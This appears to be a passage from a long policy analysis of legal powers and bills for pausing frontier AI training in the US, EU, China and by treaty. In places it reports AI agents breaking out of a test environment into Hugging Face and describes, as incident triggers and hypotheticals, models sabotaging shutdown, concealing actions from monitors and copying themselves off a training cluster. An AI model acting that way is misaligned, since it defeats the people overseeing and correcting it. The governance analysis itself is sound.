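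The administration had considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing AI models. But section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact, so Commerce could require an export licence ten days later without contradicting the order.

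The review does little for a pause even if every developer takes part. It starts when a model is nearly ready for release, and the developer can use the model internally in the meantime. A model that is excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify for review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The administration reportedly completed the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress.

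Developers may still not feel free to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a licence order. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) cites this as a sign that oversight increasingly works through existing powers and informal coordination. Such pressure can be quick, but rivals and courts have no written rule to examine.

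### Orders under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act allows voluntary agreements, which require willing companies, but other parts of the Act are compulsory. Section 705 lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it to require reports on training runs and safety tests. The government could use it again to find out who is training what, even if it had no power to stop the training.

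Title I goes further, with a priorities power that puts government orders ahead of a company's other work and an allocations power that lets the president distribute "materials, services, and facilities" as national defence requires. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that officials could use Title I against dangerous development by reserving scarce chips for companies that meet safety conditions, or by ordering companies that don't meet them to put other work first. An order that reserved 85% of a developer's chips for hospitals, businesses and defence would work much like capping its R&D at 15% of its compute.

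Such an order would be unprecedented. The government used the allocations power mainly to ration metals during the Korean War, and agencies have seldom used it since. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country, which shows the power can restrict a trade as well as encourage production. To control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. That finding would be easier to defend for AI chips than for finished models.

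In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the military's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Anthropic did not want them used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the Act might allow the government to demand an existing product on new terms, but does not clearly authorise it to demand a new product. An order to stop training would avoid that problem because it would not require the company to make anything. But a court might still object that Congress wrote the Act to get things produced.

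A developer would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant within days. The maximum criminal penalty for defying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, so the main deterrent would be the threat of prison.

The compulsory powers could also lapse, though the section on voluntary agreements does not expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, extended the powers only to December 11, 2026. The bill became law in September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If the powers lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts until Congress renews the powers, as Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains. A pending bill would extend them by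 five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency about a threat that comes largely from abroad. The government could use this power to stop a US developer from selling to foreign customers until its model passed a safety test, or to block foreign money for a training run. The law would be much harder to use against an American company that trains a model in Texas with its own money and chips.

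According to Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is a weaker basis than export law even for restricting access by foreigners. The Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected most of the emergency tariffs President Trump had imposed under the Act, partly because Congress had not clearly granted so large a power. A nationwide halt to AI training would invite the same objection.

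In a war or national emergency, section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over certain devices that emit radio-frequency radiation and could serve as long-range navigation aids. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this might cover the computers in a data centre. But nobody has used the power, and a court might doubt that Congress meant a law about radio to apply to AI training.

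### Purchasing power and broken promises

The government can also refuse to buy from a developer. After Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms in February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A developer that expected to gain billions from breaking a pause could easily give up such a contract.

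Purchasing conditions might work better on cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell to the federal government, which could require its contractors not to supply anyone who breaks the pause. The Institute for Law & AI calls such conditions novel and aggressive but thinks they would probably survive in court. The president can attach conditions to contracts by executive order if they are reasonably connected to economical and efficient purchasing. A ban on serving certain AI developers would need more justification than a condition about the product the government is buying.

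The Federal Trade Commission may be able to act against a developer that publicly promised to pause and secretly kept training. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and in 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete the face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures. It might seek the same remedy for a model trained during a promised pause. But it would have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and a developer could avoid the risk by not making a public promise.

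### Data-centre permits and electricity

A frontier data centre needs planning permission, a grid connection and usually permits for its backup generators. Officials can refuse or delay these, but the decision takes months or years and mostly affects data centres not yet running. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because of their demand for land and energy, but existing ones kept running.

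Electricity rules can affect a running data centre too. A Texas law of 2025 requires new users that draw 75 megawatts or more to be able to cut their consumption when the grid is close to failing. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be well above that threshold, drawing 140 megawatts if each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. But the law lets grid operators cut power only to prevent blackouts. An official who used a power or pollution rule as a pretext for stopping AI work would probably lose in court. Permits would also be hard to coordinate because they come from many local and state bodies, and federal policy since July 2025 has been to approve data centres faster.

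### What the European Commission can do under the AI Act

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after those duties took effect. Amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change that date. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

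The Commission can now demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict sales of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

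The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, the maximum fine is more than $12 billion. If the company expected to gain $10 billion by breaking them and had a 50% chance of being caught, the expected fine of about $6 billion would not deter it, but the prospect of also losing the European market might.

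The Commission has no clear power to stop training before a model reaches the market. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before release. A company could also use a model only for its own research and never offer it in Europe.

The Act does give the Commission early warning of models that a company plans to sell in the EU. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP, and it may know this before training ends. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle starts with its main pretraining run, so the duty to assess risks can also begin before release. The Commission could therefore tell a developer during training that it might later block the model, and the developer would have to decide whether finishing the run was still worth the cost.

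European data-protection authorities have acted faster, although for different reasons. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court, and X agreed to stop using certain European users' public posts to train its Grok model. The Irish case affected training directly, but a developer can comply with such a restriction by removing the personal data and continuing the run.

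### What China's authorities can do

China has no general AI law, but its 2023 rules on generative AI give officials strong control over services offered to the public. A provider whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, can order corrections and suspend the service. The rules exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they do not directly cover internal research, and neither does the EU's Act.

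China's broader security laws may fill that gap. The Data Security Law of 2021 provides for reviews of data processing that could affect national security. Training a model involves processing a lot of data, so officials could argue that a dangerous training run falls under the law. Review decisions are final, so the developer would have no normal appeal. This use of the law would be new, but Chinese officials would face fewer obstacles to trying it than American officials would.

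Chinese authorities have moved quickly against large companies. In July 2021 the CAC opened a security review of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed in New York, and two days later ordered app stores to remove its app. Officials can also act informally. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. China could probably stop a known training run at a large company within days if its leaders wanted to. But if they acted without publishing a rule, companies and foreign governments could not tell what they had forbidden or for how long.

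### Constitutional objections and replies

In the US, a developer might argue that a ban violates its freedom of speech. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software, because they considered source code to be speech. The Institute for Law & AI argues that model weights may deserve less protection because humans cannot read them and they only tell a computer what to do. Halting a training run is easier to defend than banning publication, since it limits the use of machines before there is anything to publish. Developers could still argue that choosing how to train a model is an editorial decision, and courts have not settled whether it is.

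Another objection is that a company should hear the evidence and be able to respond before the government shuts down its business. Anthropic got neither the details nor a hearing before it had to comply, and Legion's lawyers made the same complaint on behalf of customers. The usual reply is that some dangers are too urgent for a prior hearing. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago officials seize spoiled poultry without one because the owner could sue afterwards. That reasoning could support a halt of a few days while a judge examined the evidence, but it is a much weaker justification for a pause of several months.

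Developers might also demand compensation for idle chips and lost sales. The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, but a temporary limit on how property is used does not always count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically require compensation. A six-month pause would probably be easier to defend, although data centres lose value much faster than land.

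Critics of the June order also fear political abuse. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, written from a free-market perspective, asks whether the government now has a kill switch for American labs whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, whose author supports AI oversight, calls export control the administration's fastest and least accountable tool. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, objects that officials lacked a standard process and proportionate remedies.

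Supporters of the order can reply that the government had to act on a possible security threat with whatever powers it had. Kessler also told the House committee that he did not think more regulation would increase national security. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, so the disagreement is mostly about who decides and on what evidence.

A court may also end a pause that relies on using old laws for a new purpose. In April 1952, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because Congress had not given him that power. If a court struck down an AI pause, developers could lawfully resume training that day, even if no one had dealt with the danger.

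## Passing a law that authorises a pause

Truman lost the steel case because Congress had not given him the power he used. A statute that authorised an AI pause would remove that objection. It could also cover training and internal research, which most existing powers leave alone. Such a statute needs:

- covered parties, defined so that every developer near the frontier has to stop at the same time
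- a trigger, meaning the date, event or finding that starts the pause
- an official with the power to order it
- a standard of evidence for the official to meet
- an appeal that is quick but does not let the developer carry on in the meantime
- penalties larger than the gain from disobeying
- an end date or a procedure for lifting the pause

By the second week of December 2026, lawmakers had put forward several bills that contain some of these parts. The table compares four of them.

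| Proposal | Who it covers | What starts a restriction | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House, July 2026) | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from large models they offer to others | An incident that has already happened | Not mentioned |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Developers of the most advanced models | A government judgement that a model is unsafe | None reported, since the power concerns releases |
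| SB 27 (California, December 2026) | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research | A fixed date, then decisions by a state agency | Limits the compute available for it |
| AB 1 (California, December 2026) | Frontier developers, with the strictest duties for those that spend over $100 million a year on research | A critical safety incident | Depends on how far emergency orders can go |

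### What the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials order

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by California Democrat Ted Lieu, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown through the head of CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency. The order could go to any company that runs a large AI model, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from such models in the previous calendar year.

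A model counts as large if the compute used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, $100 million buys 33 million chip-hours, or about 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP on the chip from the earlier examples. CISA would have to update the definitions every year, so it could lower the threshold as training became more efficient.

Four kinds of incident would allow an order, provided they happen outside structured testing:

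- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the model down
- unintended conduct by the model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- concealment by the model of an ability, intention or action from the systems that monitor it or can shut it down
- a loss of control, in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The procedure would then run as follows:

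1. The company reports the incident to the Secretary within 15 days of learning about it.
2. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. On finding that an incident has occurred, the Secretary can order a proportionate response, such as cutting off certain users or shutting the model down.
3. The company obeys as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and operating data, warns users and confirms that it has complied.
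4. Officials check the confirmation through an audit, remote data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but has to obey in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal.
6. The company has 60 days from the order to seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

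The bill clearly improves on the export-control letter that Anthropic received in June. Officials would have to name an incident that fits a published definition, and the company would get the Secretary's answer within about a week. The bill also requires a report to Congress on every order, which would make it harder for the administration to punish a company merely for annoying it.

The bill's definitions are still open to dispute. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, so the company could argue that the incident happened in structured testing and did not count. Officials could reply that testing has to take place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill includes that condition in its definition of red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, but it does not define "other structured testing". The definition of concealment sets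 no minimum level of harm, so a model that hid a trivial shortcut from its monitor could technically trigger an order.

The trigger also comes late, because the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, even if tests already show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The 15 days allowed for reporting can add to the delay. In that time, a cluster of 100,000 chips could complete five runs of 10^25 FLOP.

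### Why the Act could not start a coordinated pause

The Act is designed for models that customers already use. A start-up that spent $5 billion on a model and kept it for its own research would not be a covered company, because it offers nothing to others. OpenAI and Anthropic would be covered because of the models they sell, and officials could argue that this lets them shut down an unreleased model too. But the actions the bill lists for an order all restrict running a model or accessing it.

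Officials might still try to stop training. Under the bill, an order "may include" the listed actions, which leaves room for others, and the Secretary would separately consider rules on throttling the compute allocated to a model. A developer would answer that Congress would have mentioned training if it had meant to give officials power over it. After the steel case and the Supreme Court's tariff decision, a careful drafter would not rely on the words "may include".

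The Secretary also cannot issue orders to any company other than the one at issue. If one of OpenAI's models escaped its controls, the Secretary could shut that model down while Google and Anthropic continued to work on similar ones. Alaga and Schuett's mechanism for coordinated pausing deals with this by requiring everyone with a similar model to stop. Congress could do the same by letting the Secretary extend an order to any model that shares the dangerous feature.

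Finally, the bill sets no time limit on an order, which could last until the Secretary lifted it or a court cancelled it. US securities law offers a better model, because it allows the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. In the 1970s the SEC kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that the agency could not keep renewing a suspension on the same facts. An AI statute could likewise set a fixed term and require a new finding for each renewal.

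### How the fine compares with revenue

A company that disobeyed an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Breaches of the bill's other duties would carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The maximum $20 million fine would be about 15% of daily revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year (about $137 million a day), and about 11% for Anthropic, based on its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion ($185 million a day).

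A developer ordered to shut down all its models might find it cheaper to pay the fine. Suppose it has revenue of $137 million a day and spends half of that on running the models. Shutting them down would save that half but lose all the revenue, so obeying would cost about $68 million a day, more than three times the fine. The true cost would probably be higher, because developers have to pay for much of their compute even when it is idle.

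If the Act covered secret training, the fine would deter it even less. Only a loss of more than $20 billion would deter the developer in the earlier example, and fines of $20 million a day would take 1,000 days to reach $20 billion.

For a stronger sanction, the bill lets the Secretary ask the Attorney General to sue for a court order. A judge can then impose rising fines on a company that ignores the order, or jail executives who refuse to comply. This should be enough to make a large American company switch off a public model, but a hidden training run could finish before a court learned of it.

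Setting the fine as a share of revenue would keep it from becoming a weaker deterrent as companies grow. The EU's maximum of 3% of annual revenue comes to $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. That equals 75 days of fines at the highest rate in the U.S. House bill.

### California's SB 27

The Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, is much closer to a coordinated pause because it would restrict several companies at once under the same rule. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026, with the support of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. It combines an R&D compute cap with a waiting period. Both would start on April 1, 2027, but the bill leaves blank the percentage for the cap and the number of days for the waiting period.

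The April date is ambitious, because an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. To take effect sooner, the bill would have to pass as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds majority in both houses.

During the waiting period, the developer could still train the model, test it, serve it to customers and use it for safety and security work. The period for each version would run from the last change to its weights, so a company could not register an early version, improve it and give the improved version to its researchers without a new wait. But this rule could also discourage repairs, because researchers would have to wait for the repaired version and might prefer to keep using the faulty one.

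From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could also restrict compute, delay the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require that a minimum share of compute go to reducing risk. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would first have to make formal findings and review less burdensome options. These steps would slow the office down but give the state a written record to defend in court.

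Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the California bills, thinks these powers might extend to absolute limits on model capabilities. A limit set at the level of today's best models would in effect pause frontier development. Officials could then move from pacing to a pause without a new law. The bill's supporters see this as a strength, while developers may think it gives a state agency too much discretion.

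### Late checks and blank numbers

SB 27 would require the developers it covers to publish monthly reports on what their models can do, how they divide their compute and how much faster their employees think AI makes them. Independent evaluators would verify the reports, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. But Lifland and colleagues point out that the bill does not require verification until October 1, 2028, and that the regulator would have no power to audit companies before then.

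For the first 18 months, the state would therefore have to trust each company's own figures, without any outside checks. In that time, a company whose compute grew 3.3-fold a year could expand its research compute sixfold without exceeding the cap.

The delay could also weaken the companies' protection from antitrust law. In 1943 the Supreme Court let California limit sales of raisins to support their price, because the state itself had imposed the limit. Under later rulings, companies that claim this protection must show that the state actively supervises what they do, which is difficult if the state cannot inspect their records.

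Even honest figures could mislead because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company has equal numbers of two kinds of chip. One kind is rated at twice as many operations as the other, but both do research equally fast because memory limits their speed. If the company puts all its research on the lower-rated chips, it will report a research share of 33%, although half its chips do research. A company with many kinds of chip has more room for such choices than a company with only one.

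The penalty is also unfinished. California's attorney general could seek a court order and a daily fine for each violation of up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue that the bill leaves blank, whichever is higher. For the company with revenue of $50 billion, 0.1% would be $50 million a day, while 1% would be $500 million, more than three times its daily revenue. The percentage will largely determine whether the law can deter a developer.

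Only the attorney general could enforce the law, so its effect would depend heavily on who held the office. Bonta seems willing to use such powers. According to White, Bonta recently sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had not adequately secured and monitored its models during testing.

### Support from the AI Futures Project, and its main criticism

Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, strongly support SB 27. They think it might provide an extra year, though they call that estimate quite optimistic. They would use the time to seek federal and international rules and do more safety research. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

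Their main objection is that the cap and the waiting period do not cover models trained with 10^25 FLOP or less. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new model just below that threshold could match a nine-month-old model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (6^0.75 ≈ 3.8). A nine-month waiting period would then achieve little. If research with such models also fell outside the compute cap, a company could avoid both limits. The group wants legislators to remove or rewrite the exemption.

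Removing it completely would make almost every small model and student project a regulated model, but the duties apply only to companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research. Legislators could keep that spending test, correct the way it counts research on smaller models, and cover all the AI research those companies do. University laboratories would remain exempt because their budgets are below the limit.

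The group also worries that the bill would come too late. One of its forecasters sees a 50% chance that an AI system will outperform the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. The cap would start only a month before the earliest of these dates. If this happens several years later than forecast, the blank numbers and late audits will matter less, because legislators will have time to correct them.

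Mowshowitz also endorses the bill, but he would not have a year earlier because he feared officials would implement it badly or too aggressively. Some OpenAI employees have publicly welcomed it. One employee, known online as Roon, has mixed feelings because the cap is set as a fraction of each company's compute.

### AB 1 and the proposed moratorium

Most of SB 27's provisions would apply all the time, while AB 1, a companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with emergencies. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement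 Act* (2026), from Bauer-Kahan's office, notes that it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was serious enough to require a report.

Under AB 1, developers would have to report losses of control like those of summer 2026 within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger. They would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it. The state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

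AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical incident. If an AI agent were copying itself from a training cluster to outside servers, containing the incident might require stopping the training run. The incident would not justify stopping other developers whose systems were behaving normally. AB 1 would therefore work best alongside SB 27, by giving the state early evidence of danger that it could use to tighten the limits on all developers.

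Another bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced on the same day that includes emergency shutdown plans and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium written into the statute needs no official to start it, so nobody can delay it by lobbying an agency. But legislators would have to define "self-improving" in advance, which may be hard because almost every large developer already uses AI to write some of its code.

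The political climate in California has changed since Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Newsom and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, both support new measures. Their support does not commit them to signing SB 27, which is much stricter than SB 1047.

### Amodei's plan and the Senate proposals

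Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for a federal law:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing the frontier

The plan covers evidence well, since officials would receive the company's assessments, outside testers' results and reports from evaluators working inside the company. Amodei also wants government to be able to block training itself. But the essay is an early outline, and a bill would still need exact definitions, penalties and time limits.

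Amodei opposes a general pause, but an agency with these powers could impose one by blocking every frontier developer's next model if they all crossed the same capability threshold without adequate safeguards. Unlike in a general pause, each company could resume as soon as its own model passed. This would reward companies for solving safety problems quickly, but a company that was still blocked would have a strong incentive to cheat once a rival had resumed.

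The Senate's draft is narrower. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

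A power to block releases would reduce the reward for training a dangerous model, since the developer could not sell it. But the company could still use the model to design a better one, and that head start may be worth more than the lost sales. The duty of care might discourage this if it covered internal use, but a vague duty enforced after the harm is a poor way to stop a particular training run.

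Opponents also blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before release. Compulsory access would have closed one gap in President Trump's review, which companies can decline to join. Officials would have had longer to find dangers, but access alone would not have let them act on what they found.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, announced in September 2026, is not a law and sets no penalty for breaking it. Amodei credits it with encouraging companies across the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's acceptance of embedded evaluators. Such an accord can establish practices that a later law makes compulsory. But a company that expected to gain billions by ignoring it would risk little more than bad publicity, or a deception case if it had misled its customers.

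Congress has little time to pass either federal bill. Its current session ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Binding cloud companies, chip makers and funders

All these proposals focus on companies that develop or offer AI models. The AI Kill Switch Act could cover cloud companies when they offer AI models. Amazon, for example, offers Anthropic's models to its customers, so it could receive an order to stop if it earned enough from them. But the Act would not require Amazon to check whether someone was training a forbidden model on its chips. Nothing published about the other proposals suggests that they would bind chip makers, investors or lenders.

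SB 1047 shows that legislators can write such duties into a bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it placed obligations on cloud compute providers as well as developers. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to assess whether a customer planned to train a model the bill covered, and to be able to shut down the computers that customer was using. Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, so the veto is little evidence about the duties on cloud companies.

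A federal pause statute could bind all three groups with provisions like these:

1. The agency may publish a pause notice that names the developers, the prohibited work, the reasons, and the start and end dates.
2. A compute provider may not knowingly supply compute for the prohibited work. It must add up chip-hours by beneficial owner, report every alarm within 24 hours and suspend a run when the agency orders it to.
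3. Nobody may sell, lease or deliver AI chips to a named developer without a permit.
4. Once the agency has confirmed a breach, nobody may invest in the developer or lend to it until it complies, except to pay for wages, safety work and service to existing customers.
5. Anyone who follows these rules in good faith has a defence against claims for breach of contract and under federal or state antitrust law.
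6. A company that receives an order gets the evidence within 24 hours and a hearing within seven days. The order stays in force unless a judge suspends it.
7. A developer that knowingly breaks the pause pays up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each day of the breach, and a court can make it delete the resulting model. A supplier pays up to ten times the price of what it supplied.
8. The notice lapses after 90 days. The agency may renew it only after a new finding of danger, and only Congress may extend it beyond a year.

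The ban on funding starts later than the other duties because cutting off money at the outset could bankrupt developers that obey the pause. Banks already know how to apply such a ban, since US sanctions law requires them to check their customers against lists of people and companies they may not deal with. Most of those lists concern foreigners, so Congress would have to defend using the same method against an American company.

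Developers and suppliers need different penalties. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a fine of 1% of revenue a day is $500 million, so 40 days of fines would reach the $20 billion needed in the earlier example. A breach might last only three days, so the court also needs the power to order deletion of the model. For a supplier such as Amazon, whose annual revenue exceeds $700 billion, the same rate would mean a fine of more than $7 billion a day for what might be one employee's mistake. A supplier could instead be fined ten times the price of the training run. For a run of 10^25 FLOP at $3 per chip-hour, that is about $208 million, enough to make checks worthwhile without threatening the company's survival.

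### Regulatory capture, federal override and relocation

Critics of AI safety laws often call them regulatory capture, meaning that leading companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the serious restrictions in the California bills apply only to frontier developers, so they would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This argument is convincing for SB 27's compute cap, which would hold back the leaders while smaller companies caught up. It is less convincing for companies just above a threshold. For example, a company that spends $150 million a year on research would face AB 1's strictest duties with far less money to meet them than OpenAI has.

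The leading companies could also gain influence later, when officials set the cap's percentage or decide which safety research counts. Publishing the evidence for each decision would help limit this influence, as would a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated.

The Senate draft is a more immediate threat to California's bills because it would override state AI laws. Supporters of an override argue that developers cannot follow fifty different sets of rules, but this would be less of a problem for a pause. If California capped research at 15% of compute and New York at 20%, a company could obey both by staying below 15%. State laws would conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited.

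In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. A federal law that blocked only releases and overrode California's SB 27 would leave the country with less control over training than California alone might have had. Congress could avoid this by setting a national minimum and letting states go further, as it has done in much environmental law.

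Developers might also leave California. OpenAI warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive companies out of the state. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that moving would not help because the bill covered anyone doing business in California, wherever they were headquartered. The Supreme Court gave states some support for this approach in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs.

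The pork ruling protects rules about products sold in California better than it protects limits on research done elsewhere. A developer in Texas could argue that SB 27 regulates its laboratory rather than its sales, and a court might agree. The developer could also stop selling in California, but it would lose customers in the largest state economy in the US and perhaps researchers who did not want to move. A federal law would make moving to Texas pointless, though a developer could still take its work to a country that had not joined the pause.

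## Binding other states to the same pause

A US law cannot stop a developer from training a model in a country that has no such law. That country has no duty under international law to stop the work unless it has agreed to one. A worldwide pause therefore depends on what other governments promise and whether they keep their promises.

### How an international promise reaches a company

A government normally signs a treaty, then ratifies it once its legislature approves. In the US, two-thirds of the senators voting must agree. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, three years after President Clinton had signed it.

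Ratifying a treaty binds a state but often does not bind its companies. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. The US joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass such a law until October 1998, 18 months later. A developer could finish many training runs in that time, so a pause treaty should take effect only once its members have passed the laws needed to carry it out.

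A state is responsible for its own failures, such as ignoring a prohibited training run it knew about, but not for everything a private company does on its territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require each member both to prohibit such work within its jurisdiction and to prevent it. Under its terms, if a company in one country hired an engineer in a second country to operate chips in a third, all three governments would have to stop their part of the work.

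### Treaties, matching laws, executive agreements and supplier clubs

| Form | How the US would join | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal treaty | Two-thirds of the Senate, then usually a law | Chemical Weapons Convention | Slow to negotiate and ratify |
| Matching national laws | An ordinary act of Congress | 15% minimum tax on large companies | Each country can weaken its own law |
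| Executive agreement | The president's decision | Paris climate agreement | The next president can leave |
| Supplier-state club | Officials agree on export rules | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Does not restrain the members' own developers |

An executive agreement is the fastest of these, but a later president can withdraw from it. The US joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. An executive agreement also gives the president no new power over American companies, so officials would have to enforce the pause with existing laws.

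Matching laws would fill that gap if every important country passed one. More than 130 countries agreed on a global minimum corporate tax in 2021, and dozens have since put it into law. US officials helped negotiate the agreement, but Congress has not enacted it. A pause law could reduce the risk of a country stopping before the others by taking effect only when certain other countries have passed equivalent laws.

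In a supplier-state club, governments that control a scarce product agree on who may buy it. One example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. A club for AI chips would need few members because few countries can supply the chips and the machines that make them. But members can put other interests ahead of the controls. In 2008, at the urging of the US, the nuclear group exempted India from one of its main rules. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a broader club for weapons and technology with military uses, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so a single member can block a new control.

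### A draft treaty led by the US and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, with these limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
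| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run beforehand |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

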